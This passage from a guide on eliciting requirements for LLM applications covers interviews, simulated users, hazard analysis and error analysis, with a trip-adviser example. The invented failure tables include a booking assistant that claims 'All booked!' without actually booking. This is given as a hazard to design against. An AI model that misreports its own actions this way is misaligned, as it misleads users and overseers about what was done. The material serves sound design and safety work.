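2. The model goes through the transcript again, this time with the extracted requirements and a description of the company's software tools, and infers requirements that nobody stated. For each one it gives the problem, a way to solve it with the existing tools and the likely benefit.

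In one interview, a participant wanted a single place to see how analysts were performing and which questions they kept asking colleagues. The first step produced a user story about sorting those questions automatically. The second produced a suggestion to transcribe and screen recorded calls, because team leads were spending two hours a month per analyst listening to them.

The extraction step found all the stated requirements that the researchers had found by hand, but 27% of its output was wrong, even at the best of four randomness settings. Most of the errors came from remarks that a task was done manually, which the model misclassified as requests to automate it. The step produced 22 user stories from twelve hours of conversation, and about 16 of them were correct.

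The inference step produced 104 further requirements. Two experts at eSentire who were not among the study's authors rated each one by how much time it would save:

| Rating | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would save time | 73% | 77% |
| Uncertain | 14% | 7% |
| Would save no time, or cost time | 13% | 16% |

The 75% is an average over two experts who disagreed somewhat. One expected large savings from 27% of the ideas and the other from 57%, and they agreed only moderately on which ideas would save any time (kappa 0.54). In about half of their comments they complained about missing technical detail, and in another 16% they said that the suggested tool couldn't do the job.

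The interviewees were real employees talking about their work, so the results are more relevant than any number of role-plays. But the experts judged only whether an idea looked useful, and nobody asked the interviewees whether they needed any of the 104 ideas. It is also unknown how many unstated needs the model missed. The method still seems well worth using to find questions for the next round of interviews, since each expert needed only four to five hours for the review. A team working on the trip adviser would have to make the model look for, say, things that travellers had to find out for themselves instead of chores that software could take over.

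### Building personas and requests

A team that has nobody to interview yet, or wants more test requests than its members can write, can invent users. A persona is a short description of a fictional user, such as "a retired teacher who has never flown", and a model can write the requests that such a person might send.

Just asking a model for fifty travel requests tends to produce fifty similar ones. A more systematic way is to list a few characteristics that might change what a good reply looks like, and then combine them. For the trip adviser, these could be:

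- **User:** first-time flyer, parent with a toddler, wheelchair user, person with two passports
- **Trip:** weekend in the home country, city break abroad, beach week abroad, rail tour of three countries
- **Complication:** none, passport about to expire, storm season, very small budget, main sight closed on the only free day

This gives 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 combinations. The team gives the model one combination at a time, asks for a message in that person's words, sends the message to the adviser and checks what a good reply would have needed. Four invented examples:

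| Combination | Generated request | Requirement it might yield |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, rail tour, expiring passport | "10 days by train with our 2-year-old in July. My passport runs out in September, does that matter?" | Tell the user to check passport rules for every country on the route and every traveller. |
| Wheelchair user, city break, sight closed | "I only have Monday free and I really want to see the palace. I use a wheelchair." | If a sight is closed, suggest an alternative that meets the same access needs. |
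| Two passports, beach week, storm season | "Want a cheap beach in September, I have two passports if that helps." | Ask which passport the user will travel on before discussing entry rules. |
| First-time flyer, home country, no complication | "First flight ever, just a weekend at the coast. What do I do at the airport?" | Leave out visa advice on domestic trips. |

The combinations are useful because some needs arise only when two circumstances occur together. A developer who thinks about wheelchairs will remember step-free stations, and one who thinks about closing days will suggest another museum, but neither may think to check whether that museum has a lift. The team can include every pair of values in 20 requests by going through the 20 pairings of user and complication and rotating the type of trip.

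Conditional requirements also come up more often. Three of the four types of trip cross a border, so if the adviser omits the visa reminder half the time it's needed, seven outputs are enough to expose the gap with 95% probability. If only one trip in five crossed a border, it would take 29. But the share of bad replies in such a test is a poor guide to how often real users will get one, because real travellers aren't spread evenly over the list.

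The list also limits what the team can find. A traveller whose medicine is illegal at the destination won't appear in any of the 80 combinations, because nobody listed "carries medicine" as a value. The values should therefore come from interviews and complaints where possible. A model can suggest more, some of them good, but its suggestions alone don't show that such users exist and matter.

### Elicitron and the imaginary campers

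Ataei, Cheong and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitron*, went further and interviewed the personas. Their system, built on GPT-4-Turbo, first generates a set of users for a product, here a tent. Personas requested separately were rather alike. Requesting all 20 together, which kept the earlier ones in the model's context, produced a more varied set and was the only method that generated military, humanitarian and field research workers.

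Each persona then imagines using the product and records an action, an observation and a difficulty at each step. An elderly camper with arthritis, for example, can't grip the small zip on the entrance and finds it painful to put the poles together. Finally, the system interviews the persona with this experience as context, and the camper asks for large zips and poles that click together.

Ataei and colleagues compared the system with a 2007 study that had interviewed 20 people about tents after giving them an unusual experience, such as camping with a blindfold or oven mittens on. They counted latent needs, meaning needs that would significantly change the design or that offered an innovative insight. Personas the model generated freely averaged 8.8 latent needs each. The average rose to 9.9 when the prompt asked for atypical users, and to 10.9 when the researchers chose the personas themselves.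 All three averages were higher than that of the human interviewees.

Several problems weaken the comparison. The researchers reworded the interview questions to ask for "any innovative insights", which is very close to what they were counting. The 2007 study reported only an average, so they couldn't test whether the difference could be due to chance. They also counted needs per persona, and 20 personas from one model may well repeat each other. Most importantly, no camper said whether they had any of these needs. A model that produces many plausible ideas will score well on this measure even if real campers care about few of them.

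The whole experiment cost about $2.40 in model fees, compared with the $1,000 to $2,000 that Griffin and Hauser estimated for a single interview. Because the ideas cost so little, they can be worth having even if they aren't very reliable. One persona, a camper in a wheelchair, asked for every zip, vent and light to be within reach from a seated position. A design team could easily have overlooked this need, and can check it by asking one wheelchair user.

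### Simulated patients and real people

To find out whether simulated users can stand in for people, researchers have to give both the same task. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did this in a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves as the patient in everyday medical situations, choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites.

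The researchers also gave the full descriptions straight to the three models. Later they repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient and consulting the same models:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a model did no better than the control group at choosing an action and did worse at naming conditions. With simulated patients, scores also fell below the model's own, but by less than with people, so simulated patients were a better test than none. But their results gave almost no indication of where people would have trouble. People were no more likely to name the right conditions in situations where simulated patients did, and the two groups' success at choosing an action was only weakly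 related. The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and situation, either all ten attempts led to the right action or all ten led to a wrong one.

Two problems in the transcripts may explain what went wrong for the people. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's opening message left out information the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but they typically offered about two possibilities, most of them wrong, and people often failed to pick the right one. These problems suggest at least two requirements for a medical assistant. It should ask about missing symptoms before giving advice, and it should make clear which possibility matters most. A team that tested the model only on complete descriptions would have had little reason to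 write down either requirement.

The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache may describe it better, or may panic. The three models also date from 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether this will help their users, and a model that already scored 95% on its own had little room to improve on that measure.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

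Two 2026 studies made a similar comparison for agents, using τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service for an airline or an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

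Simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They tended to supply names, order numbers and dates at the start, while people gave out information gradually. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. People also complained more when they were unhappy. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same survey as the human customers, it gave the agent much higher ratings than people did for human-likeness and willingness to use it again.

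A cooperative simulated user hides some of the requirements. A simulated traveller might write, "I am an Indian citizen planning a trip to China with my two children from 7 to 14 July." The adviser can answer that without asking anything. If a real traveller writes "china in july, ideas?", the team discovers that the adviser has to ask about nationality before it says anything about visas. It therefore helps to have the model shorten its requests and hold back details until the adviser asks for them.

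Simulators also imitate some people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. Among Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The gap was 19 points among those aged 55 and over, although only 22 people in that age group spoke AAVE. Simulated and human success rates differed by an average of 11.7 points for Standard American English and 20.3 for AAVE. A team that relied on simulated customers would therefore be more likely to miss problems affecting AAVE speakers, whom the agent already served less well.

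Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulations underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Task selection may explain part of this pattern, because the hardest tasks were those the agent had failed five times out of five with a simulated customer, and it would probably do a little better on such tasks in any second attempt. The agent's success rate also depended on which model played the customer, rising from 67.0% to 75.9% over the full set of shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7.

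More realistic simulators may be possible, but nobody has a reliable method for building them. Zhou and colleagues review earlier work, including Dou and colleagues (2025), who found that simulators agreed better with human ratings when given user profiles, and Naous and colleagues (2025), who found that better assistants don't make better simulators. In a small trial of 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

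The people in these studies also followed a script and had no real parcel to return or flight to catch, so the comparisons show how people talk to an agent when they are told what to want. Neither study was designed to find out what customers would want by themselves. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. For that smaller set, a team looking for requirements could recruit people who have their own trips to plan and let them decide what to ask.

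## Brainstorming failures and analysing hazards

A team can find requirements by imagining how the application might fail someone, then writing a requirement that would prevent each failure. Interviews and simulated users start instead with what somebody wants from the application. Imagining failures requires neither users nor a working product, so a team can begin in the first week.

### Asking what could go wrong

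Brainstorming failures can be as simple as spending an hour with colleagues at a whiteboard, but few developers seem to do it without encouragement. For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who write prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about possible harms while writing prompts, but none of the six without it did.

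As in interviews, a general question such as "What are the risks?" gets a vague answer like "it could be biased". In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) found many similarly vague risks in the documentation developers publish with their models, including "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion". They recommend that a risk description include at least the situation in which the harm might occur.

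Models need the same guidance. The brainstorming assistant in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) prompts GPT-4.1 to produce a single risk in under ten words, written as a verb and an object, with details of how it comes about. The prompt includes a good example, "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality", and a bad one, "Creates bias in the system".

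A team working on the trip adviser might ask a model, or one another, "It is three months after launch, and a customer is demanding a refund because of an itinerary. Who is the customer, what did the adviser write and what happened on the trip?" Treating the failure as a fact saves the team from arguing about whether it could happen. An answer might be that a couple missed the last ferry because the adviser had used the summer timetable. The resulting requirement might be "If part of the trip depends on a seasonal service, tell the user to check the timetable for their dates."

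When Wang and colleagues later asked 42 people to list harms, most began with faults in the technology, such as a wrong summary. People who start there can easily miss the harm that accurate output can cause. For example, a travel adviser that accurately recommends the same quiet village to everyone could fill it with tourists.

### Tools that suggest topics and harms

*Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) presents Weaver, a tool meant to help testers find topics beyond the few they already have in mind. The tester types in a starting topic, such as "online toxicity". Weaver then prompts a language model with questions based on 25 general relations, such as what types of the thing exist, what motivates it and how people do it. One answer is that people spread toxicity through misinformation. Weaver repeats the questions for the answers to produce a second layer of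 topics.

The full set would overwhelm most people, so Weaver first displays ten topics that are relevant but differ from each other. It looks for a group *G* of ten with a high value of

*D*(*G*) + *α* × *R*(*G*),

where *D* is the total distance in meaning between the topics, *R* is their total relevance to the starting topic and *α* sets the balance. Comparing every possible group would take too long, so Weaver drops the lowest-scoring topic again and again until ten remain. The tester can expand any of them or add others by hand.

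Yang and colleagues compared Weaver's topics for four subjects with lists from other sources, which averaged 144 topics, and found that Weaver had covered 91% of the listed topics. For two of the subjects, students working without Weaver wrote the lists. The result therefore shows that the model covers most of what people think of anyway, but not how much both miss. Some of the missing topics were combinations, such as fossil fuel use in developing countries. Inventing users with several characteristics at once is a better way to find those.

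In the main experiment, 20 graduate students tested how well ChatGPT could identify a text's stance on feminism and on climate change, using Weaver for one subject but not the other. With Weaver, they identified 57.6% more topics worth testing, and these fell into 47.7% more clusters of similar topics. But they found about 11 failing test cases either way. Yang and colleagues expect Weaver to help testers find more failures in longer sessions, once unaided testers run out of topics, which is plausible but untested. Weaver's suggestions also seemed to displace some of the students' own ideas. Students using it rarely looked at women in science and technology, which others did explore. It's probably best to brainstorm before opening the tool.

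The starting topic also affects how useful the suggestions are. One developer in a case study was building a tool to explain unfamiliar code and at first got only generic suggestions. The suggestions became much more useful when the developer narrowed the topic to the difficulties novice programmers have with data visualisation code. This was the first time the developer had stated the product's purpose so explicitly, and by then it was too late for a major redesign.

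Other tools suggest harms directly. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses a model to describe how common kinds of AI misbehaviour could affect different stakeholders. Wang and colleagues, who built on this idea for Farsight, report that the evaluation of *AHA!* consisted of interviews with responsible AI researchers. Farsight works inside the program where a developer writes prompts. It displays news reports about incidents with similar applications and generates a tree of possible uses, stakeholders and harms for the developer to edit. For a classifier of toxic text, it suggested that an HR department might use the classifier to screen job applicants. One participant then realised that this could harm the company's efforts to hire a more diverse workforce.

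The 42 participants listed harms for an email summariser, used one of three aids on another application, and then listed harms for an article summariser without help. Farsight users listed 2.4 more harms the second time, and users of a simpler version listed 3.0 more. A written guide based on existing checklists made almost no difference.

Seven raters judged the additional harms to be no more likely or severe on average. But the raters barely agreed with each other (kappa 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so their ratings were unlikely to reveal a difference in quality. The change in how participants approached the task may matter more than the number of additional harms. One participant said that after using Farsight, "I was thinking more about people who were actually using the product."

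Participants found the news reports less helpful than the other features, partly because many were about rather different applications. A team may learn more from past cases it chooses itself. *RiskLens* (2026) describes one tool for this, BLIP, which collects and summarises undesirable consequences of technology from online articles.

### Scoring failures

Brainstorming produces a list in no particular order. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an established method in safety engineering, adds a way to rank it. The team goes through the application part by part, writes down how each part could fail and what would follow, and then rates every failure from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three ratings gives a priority score. The ratings here are illustrative:

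| Failure of the trip adviser | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the user to a sight that is closed that day | 5 | 7 | 5 | 175 |
| Omits a visa rule | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |
| Formats the itinerary badly | 2 | 9 | 2 | 36 |

The detection rating is particularly useful for LLM applications because it raises the score of failures that developers tend to overlook, such as the missing visa rule.

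The multiplication is harder to defend. The ratings are ordinal, so they rank failures but don't measure the distances between them. An 8 is worse than a 5, but not necessarily 1.6 times as bad. A closed palace wastes an afternoon, while a refusal at the check-in desk can ruin the whole holiday. If the team had rated that refusal 9 instead of 8, the three failures would stay in the same order of severity, but the visa rule would score 189 and move to the top.

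Multiplying the ratings can also give a disastrous failure a low score. A failure that could kill someone (10) but hardly ever happens (1) and is moderately difficult to notice (4) scores 40, barely more than bad formatting. A team can avoid both problems by keeping the worksheet but dealing with the most severe failures first, whatever their scores.

Engineers at carmakers that follow the safety standard ISO 26262 rate how severe a hazardous event would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it, then look up the combination in a table instead of multiplying the ratings. Language models are bad at supplying these ratings. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on cases of unexpected acceleration that certified engineers had already analysed. Given a few examples, the models nearly always identified the people at risk.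 But the best score for the final risk class was only 0.261, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights every class equally. A few simple rules did better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt at judging how well the driver could control the car.

Telling the models to write out their reasoning first made some errors worse. The share of hazardous cases that they wrongly assigned to the class needing no special safety measures rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. The models also left out important circumstances, such as a bend in the road or a slippery surface. Wu and colleagues studied driving rather than travel and covered only one kind of malfunction, but their results are a good reason to have models suggest failures and people rate them.

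### Working backwards from losses

FMEA is best suited to parts that break. An LLM application can do harm even when every part works as designed. For example, a traveller can come to harm by trusting a fluent itinerary that the model wrote and the website displayed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is meant for problems that arise from how people and components interact.

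Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, tried a modified version on an assistant that recommends hiking trails. It runs inside ChatGPT, looks up trails on the AllTrails website and has few safeguards beyond its prompt. GPT-4o suggested most of the material, and the researchers selected and edited it. STPA has four steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** The analyst lists the stakeholders, what each of them values and the losses they could suffer. For each loss, the analyst then identifies hazards, the states of the system that could lead to it. Hong and colleagues listed 20 stakeholders, including local businesses and trail managers, with 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2.
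2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of the controllers, meaning the people and programs that keep the system safe, with the actions they take and the feedback they receive. The trail assistant had hardly any controllers, so GPT-4o suggested 10 to 15 safeguards for each hazard. The researchers developed safeguards for three hazards: poor personalisation, a lack of monitoring and the absence of any way for users to withdraw consent.
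3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** The analyst considers how each action could cause a hazard. One of the actions was a data scientist changing the model or the prompt, which could make the assistant unstable if it happened without thorough testing.
4. **Explain how they could happen.** A data scientist might, for example, trust a new model version without checking how it works with the trail website.

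Steps 3 and 4 revealed the same problem that unstated requirements run into after a model update, without anyone having to run two models. They also showed that nothing ensured anyone would look at the planned monitoring dashboard, one of the new safeguards, or keep responding after many false alarms. The researchers added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms and a monthly check-in with the person responsible.

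To turn a hazard into a requirement, the team starts by stating its opposite. One of the 50 hazards was "System recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions." The opposite is that the assistant must not recommend trails in hazardous conditions, which STPA calls a constraint. That is too vague to judge an output against, so the team also has to decide which conditions count as hazardous and what the assistant should do about them. The requirement might then be "If an official weather warning covers the trail on the day of the hike, state the warning first and suggest another day or trail."

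A tester can now write a request for a day with a storm warning and check the reply. The requirement also shows that changing the prompt won't be enough, because the assistant needs access to weather warnings. If someone later wants to delete the rule to make replies shorter, the team can trace it to the loss it prevents, injury to a hiker.

### When the application takes actions

Step 3 is even more useful for an application that acts through tools. Suppose the travel company lets the trip adviser make bookings. Hong and colleagues checked whether each action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, too long or stopped early. These invented examples apply the same checklist to bookings:

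| Problem | What the assistant does | Requirement it might yield |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Writes "All booked!" without contacting the airline | Call a trip booked only after receiving a confirmation number. |
| Incorrect | Books under a nickname that doesn't match the passport | Before paying, show the names, dates and price and wait for the user to confirm them. |
| Mistimed | Pays an hour after the user agreed, when the fare has gone up | If the price has changed since the user agreed, ask again. |
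| Out of order | Cancels the old flight, then finds that the new one is full | Confirm the replacement before cancelling the original. |
| Too long | Keeps retrying a slow hotel website and books three rooms | After a timeout, check whether the booking exists before trying again. |
| Stopped early | Books the outbound flight, fails to book the return and ends the conversation | If part of a booking fails, list what is booked and offer to cancel it. |

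A developer who tests a booking assistant on a few easy trips may never see the last four. The conversations can also look normal, so a tester has to compare what the assistant wrote with what it did. The checklist identifies fewer possible failures for an application that only answers questions, although the actions of the people who maintain the application are still worth checking.

### Checking analyses that models write

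STPA lists can grow quickly, so it is tempting to leave them to a model. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that even a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that could lead to losses. They had GPT-4o generate 50 of each for the STPA handbook's example of an aircraft braking system, and people familiar with the method checked the results.

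The annotators judged 39 of the unsafe actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five wrong. They also accepted 49 of the 50 loss scenarios as useful, which is hard to believe because the prompt included hazards from unrelated systems in the handbook, and 22 of the scenarios were linked to hazards like these. One described a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data, which may be a sensible scenario but isn't useful for designing aircraft brakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which at most about half of the model's output was correct.

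*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes common faults in such analyses. A model may, for example, cite a safety standard that doesn't exist or write a constraint that nobody can test, such as "the system should be safe". The paper's tool creates a slot for each type of unsafe action under every control action, and the model has to fill the slot or explain why that type doesn't apply. Programs then search the analysis for vague wording, unverified standards and missing links. If they find errors, the tool won't produce the final report until an engineer fixes them or gives a reason for overriding the block. A second model can repeat the analysis to show where the two disagree.

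A team could copy most of these checks with little effort, but they mainly catch problems of form. A hazard can be specific and properly linked and still be irrelevant. The slots also cover only the actions on the list. If nobody remembers to list that the trip adviser can issue refunds, the tool won't create a slot for a refund that goes to the wrong person.

### Could someone have anticipated it?

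Hong and colleagues argue that calling a consequence "unintended" shows only that nobody anticipated it, and that systematic analysis could have revealed many of these problems in advance. Their example gives this some support, because they say they would not have thought of the hazard about sensitive areas and dangerous conditions without the analysis, and that hazard clearly deserves a requirement. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) similarly concludes that developers could have prevented some recorded AI failures by applying existing research.

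Still, this is one example, which the researchers chose and analysed themselves. They didn't compare their list with what later went wrong, or with what an hour of free brainstorming would have produced. Such a comparison would also need care, because almost any complaint will resemble one of 1,159 hazards. Listing a hazard helps a team only if somebody picks it out and acts on it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis quickly becomes unmanageable and that developers must decide what matters. Their own selection shows why this decision is important, since none of the three hazards for which they developed safeguards involved dangerous conditions. They may, however, have picked those three mainly to illustrate the method.

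Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, are less optimistic. The phrase "failures of imagination" comes from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for visions of the future too limited to include what happens. They examined 35 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a large AI conference that had asked researchers to describe the possible harms of their work. Some researchers considered only war or mass disaster, some left responsibility to future engineers and users, and some in effect just promoted their work.

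Boyarskaya and colleagues warn that checklists can narrow people's imagination further, because they are general and reflect their writers' often hidden assumptions. They also cite David Collingridge's dilemma, in which nobody can foresee why a technology should change while it is easy to change, and change has become expensive by the time the reason is clear.

The objection applies to STPA as well. The six-item checklist covers many ways for an action to go wrong, but the team has to supply the actions, stakeholders and losses. For example, a traveller's violent former partner might ask the booking assistant which hotel the traveller is staying at. If nobody thinks of the former partner at the start, going through the later steps more carefully is unlikely to reveal the risk.

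However, Boyarskaya and colleagues studied short statements by researchers, most of whom probably had little practice writing them. This is good evidence that people often fail to imagine harms, but weaker evidence that they couldn't imagine them with a method and more time. Boyarskaya and colleagues recommend thinking systematically about stakeholders and uses, which is much of STPA's first step. They also want affected people and domain experts to take part, whereas Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest the stakeholders and their losses.

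Both accounts seem right about different gaps. A systematic method can get a developer to ask what might happen to a family at the border, but the developer needs someone who knows that border to add that officers may turn back a child travelling with one parent and no letter from the other.

Records of real incidents give some idea of what people tend to overlook. Rao and colleagues compared the risks that developers mention in their models' documentation with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI:

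| Kind of risk | Share of risks developers mention | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| Safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Developers focused mostly on what the model might do wrong, and much less on how people might misuse it. The trip adviser's team could therefore set aside part of its brainstorming session for fraud. Someone might, for instance, create a website for a hotel that doesn't exist and wait for the adviser to recommend it. That suggests the requirement "Recommend only accommodation listed by an approved booking partner."

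These percentages are at best a rough guide. The developers were documenting models rather than finished applications, and the comparison included duplicates, with 96% of the documentation's risk sections being exact copies of others. News reports over-represent dramatic cases and rarely cover ones like a traveller left without a visa. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that AI-related harms are systematically underreported.

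Comparing categories also can't show whether anyone foresaw a particular incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) similarly assigns shared labels to 1,901 incidents and to the risks that companies disclose. A better test would compare the lists that teams wrote before launch, item by item, with what happened afterwards. No published study seems to have done this for LLM applications, but a team can do it for its own product by saving its list on launch day and checking, for each later complaint, whether the problem was missing from the list or was listed with a low priority.

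## Finding requirements by reading model outputs

Once a prototype runs, a team can read its outputs to see how it fails instead of having to imagine how it might. Error analysis is a systematic way to do this. Someone reads traces, the full records of single interactions, and notes what is wrong in each one. They then group the notes into kinds of failure, each of which suggests a requirement.

### Error analysis on three itineraries

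Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, explain how to apply the method to LLM applications. They have taught it to thousands of engineers and product managers, and their advice rests on that experience rather than on experiments. With a last step added for requirements, it goes roughly like this:

1. Gather varied inputs. Before launch, the team can invent them by combining kinds of user, trip and complication.
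2. Run the prototype on each input and save the traces.
3. Read each trace and write a short note, in ordinary words, about the first thing that is wrong.
4. Put notes about the same kind of failure into a group, name the group and count the notes in it.
5. For each group, write a requirement that would have prevented the failure.

The team then reads more traces until they stop revealing new kinds of failure. These three invented examples show what the notes might look like for the trip adviser:

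| Request | Part of the output | Reader's note |
|---|---|---|
| "Long weekend in Lisbon with my mum, who's 74. We like food and old buildings." | "Saturday: climb to the castle, wander down through Alfama, then walk up to Graça for the sunset." | Two steep climbs in one day with a 74-year-old. |
| "Day trip from Osaka to Kyoto. I have to be back by nine." | "9:00–10:30 Fushimi Inari. 10:30–11:30 Arashiyama bamboo grove. 11:30–12:30 Golden Pavilion. [...] 20:00 train to Osaka." | No time to get from one place to the next. |
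| "We land in Rome at 6 on Saturday morning. What should we do that day?" | "7:00 breakfast near the Pantheon. 8:00 Vatican Museums." | At 7 they'll still be at the airport. |

The Kyoto traveller would also miss the train home, but only because everything before it runs late. The reader doesn't need to note this separately, since fixing the travel times would probably fix it too. Husain and Shankar therefore suggest starting with the first failure in each trace, although a reader with enough time can note all the unrelated failures.

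The Kyoto and Rome notes belong in one group because both plans leave out the time it takes to get somewhere. The requirement might be "Show the travel time between stops and include it in the schedule. After a flight, start the first activity at least two hours after landing."

The Lisbon note is harder to turn into a requirement. The mother may be a good climber, and a rule against climbs for older travellers could annoy the people it is supposed to help. A safer requirement is "If the user mentions an older traveller, state how much climbing each day involves and offer a way to avoid it." The team can then ask a few older travellers whether they want this.

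Some of the notes will describe problems that the model didn't cause. *AI Evals*, a longer guide by Husain and Shankar, gives the example of a support assistant that tells a customer an order has shipped but doesn't include a tracking link. The reader should note the missing link even if the assistant has no way to look one up. The guide also advises leaving causes for later, because readers who don't stop to diagnose each failure write better notes and get through more traces.

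### Reading without a checklist

*AI Evals* advises against writing a detailed list of criteria first and then checking the outputs against it, because reviewers can concentrate so hard on the list that they overlook everything else. In the guide's example, a support assistant passes every refund request to a human, as company policy requires. A reviewer with a checklist would mark this as correct, while someone who reads a few of the conversations may notice how much the process frustrates customers.

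Software can do some of the reading. In Husain (2026), *Automating Error Analysis*, an AI agent updates the list of failures while a person writes notes. The agent also checks earlier traces for each new pattern and picks the next ones to read. Husain advises that the person annotate the first 30 or so traces alone, since early suggestions from the agent can bias what the person notices. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, similarly complain that many tools push teams towards automatic scores before anyone has looked at the data.

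People also need to supervise a model when it groups the notes. *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (Bakshi, 2025) describes a lesson from Husain and Shankar's course in which ChatGPT proposed groups for a set of notes but missed one, "Did not invoke tool". A note about a booking assistant that writes "All booked!" without contacting the airline would belong in that group. The course therefore has people assign the notes to the model's groups by hand, and they soon notice when a note doesn't fit any of them.

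The choice of reader also affects which requirements are found. *Should product managers and engineers collaborate on error analysis?* (2025) observes that engineers catch technical faults, such as a failed search, while product managers catch confusing replies and missing features. But for most small and medium-sized companies, *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends giving the final say to a single domain expert, whom it calls a "benevolent dictator". This prevents long arguments about what counts as good, though needs the expert can't see may go unrecorded, so the expert should at least read other readers' notes.

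Husain and Shankar advise teams to write automated checks for errors they discover rather than errors they imagine, since nobody can anticipate everything that might break. This is reasonable for checks, which cost money to build and maintain, but it would be bad advice for requirements. Reading traces rarely reveals serious failures that almost never happen, and a hazard analysis costs little compared with automated checks.

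### Where one set of requirements came from

Yang and colleagues used three methods to collect the 60 requirements for their experiments on unstated requirements:

| Method | Share of the 60 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Error analysis | 41.7% | 25 |
| Existing prompts | 35% | 21 |
| Brainstorming | 23.3% | 14 |

Only three of the 21 requirements from existing prompts (14%) were conditional, compared with 21 of the other 39 (54%). The difference is large, but the first group came from just three prompts.

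GPT-4o carried out all three methods, so the comparison does not show that people would find nearly twice as much through error analysis as through brainstorming. For error analysis, GPT-4o criticised the replies of three smaller models to 30 inputs per task and suggested requirements that were missing. For brainstorming, it listed behaviours whose absence would annoy users, with an instruction to avoid "unrealistic edge cases". That instruction excludes some of the rare but serious failures that make brainstorming worthwhile.

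How the researchers filtered the lists also affects the shares. They kept every requirement from existing prompts, reasoning that a developer had already approved it, but kept the others only if at least one of three annotators chose them. The number from existing prompts therefore depends mostly on how long those prompts were. The trip adviser's prompt seems to have supplied nine requirements and the code-explanation prompt only five.

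Yang and colleagues also removed near-duplicates and told GPT-4o not to repeat requirements already on the list. If two methods would both have found the visa reminder, it was counted under only one of them. The shares describe how this list came about, so they are a poor guide to how a team should divide its time among the methods.

### How criteria change during grading

The advice to read outputs before writing criteria draws heavily on an earlier study, *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). It presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a prompt's outputs. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as short programs or as instructions for another model. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs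 as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the candidates that agree best with those marks.

Nine people who build LLM products tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. They worked with a prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet, describe each in a sentence and leave out hashtags. Six participants began by having EvalGen suggest criteria, and one began by writing a criterion. Only two graded some outputs before choosing criteria.

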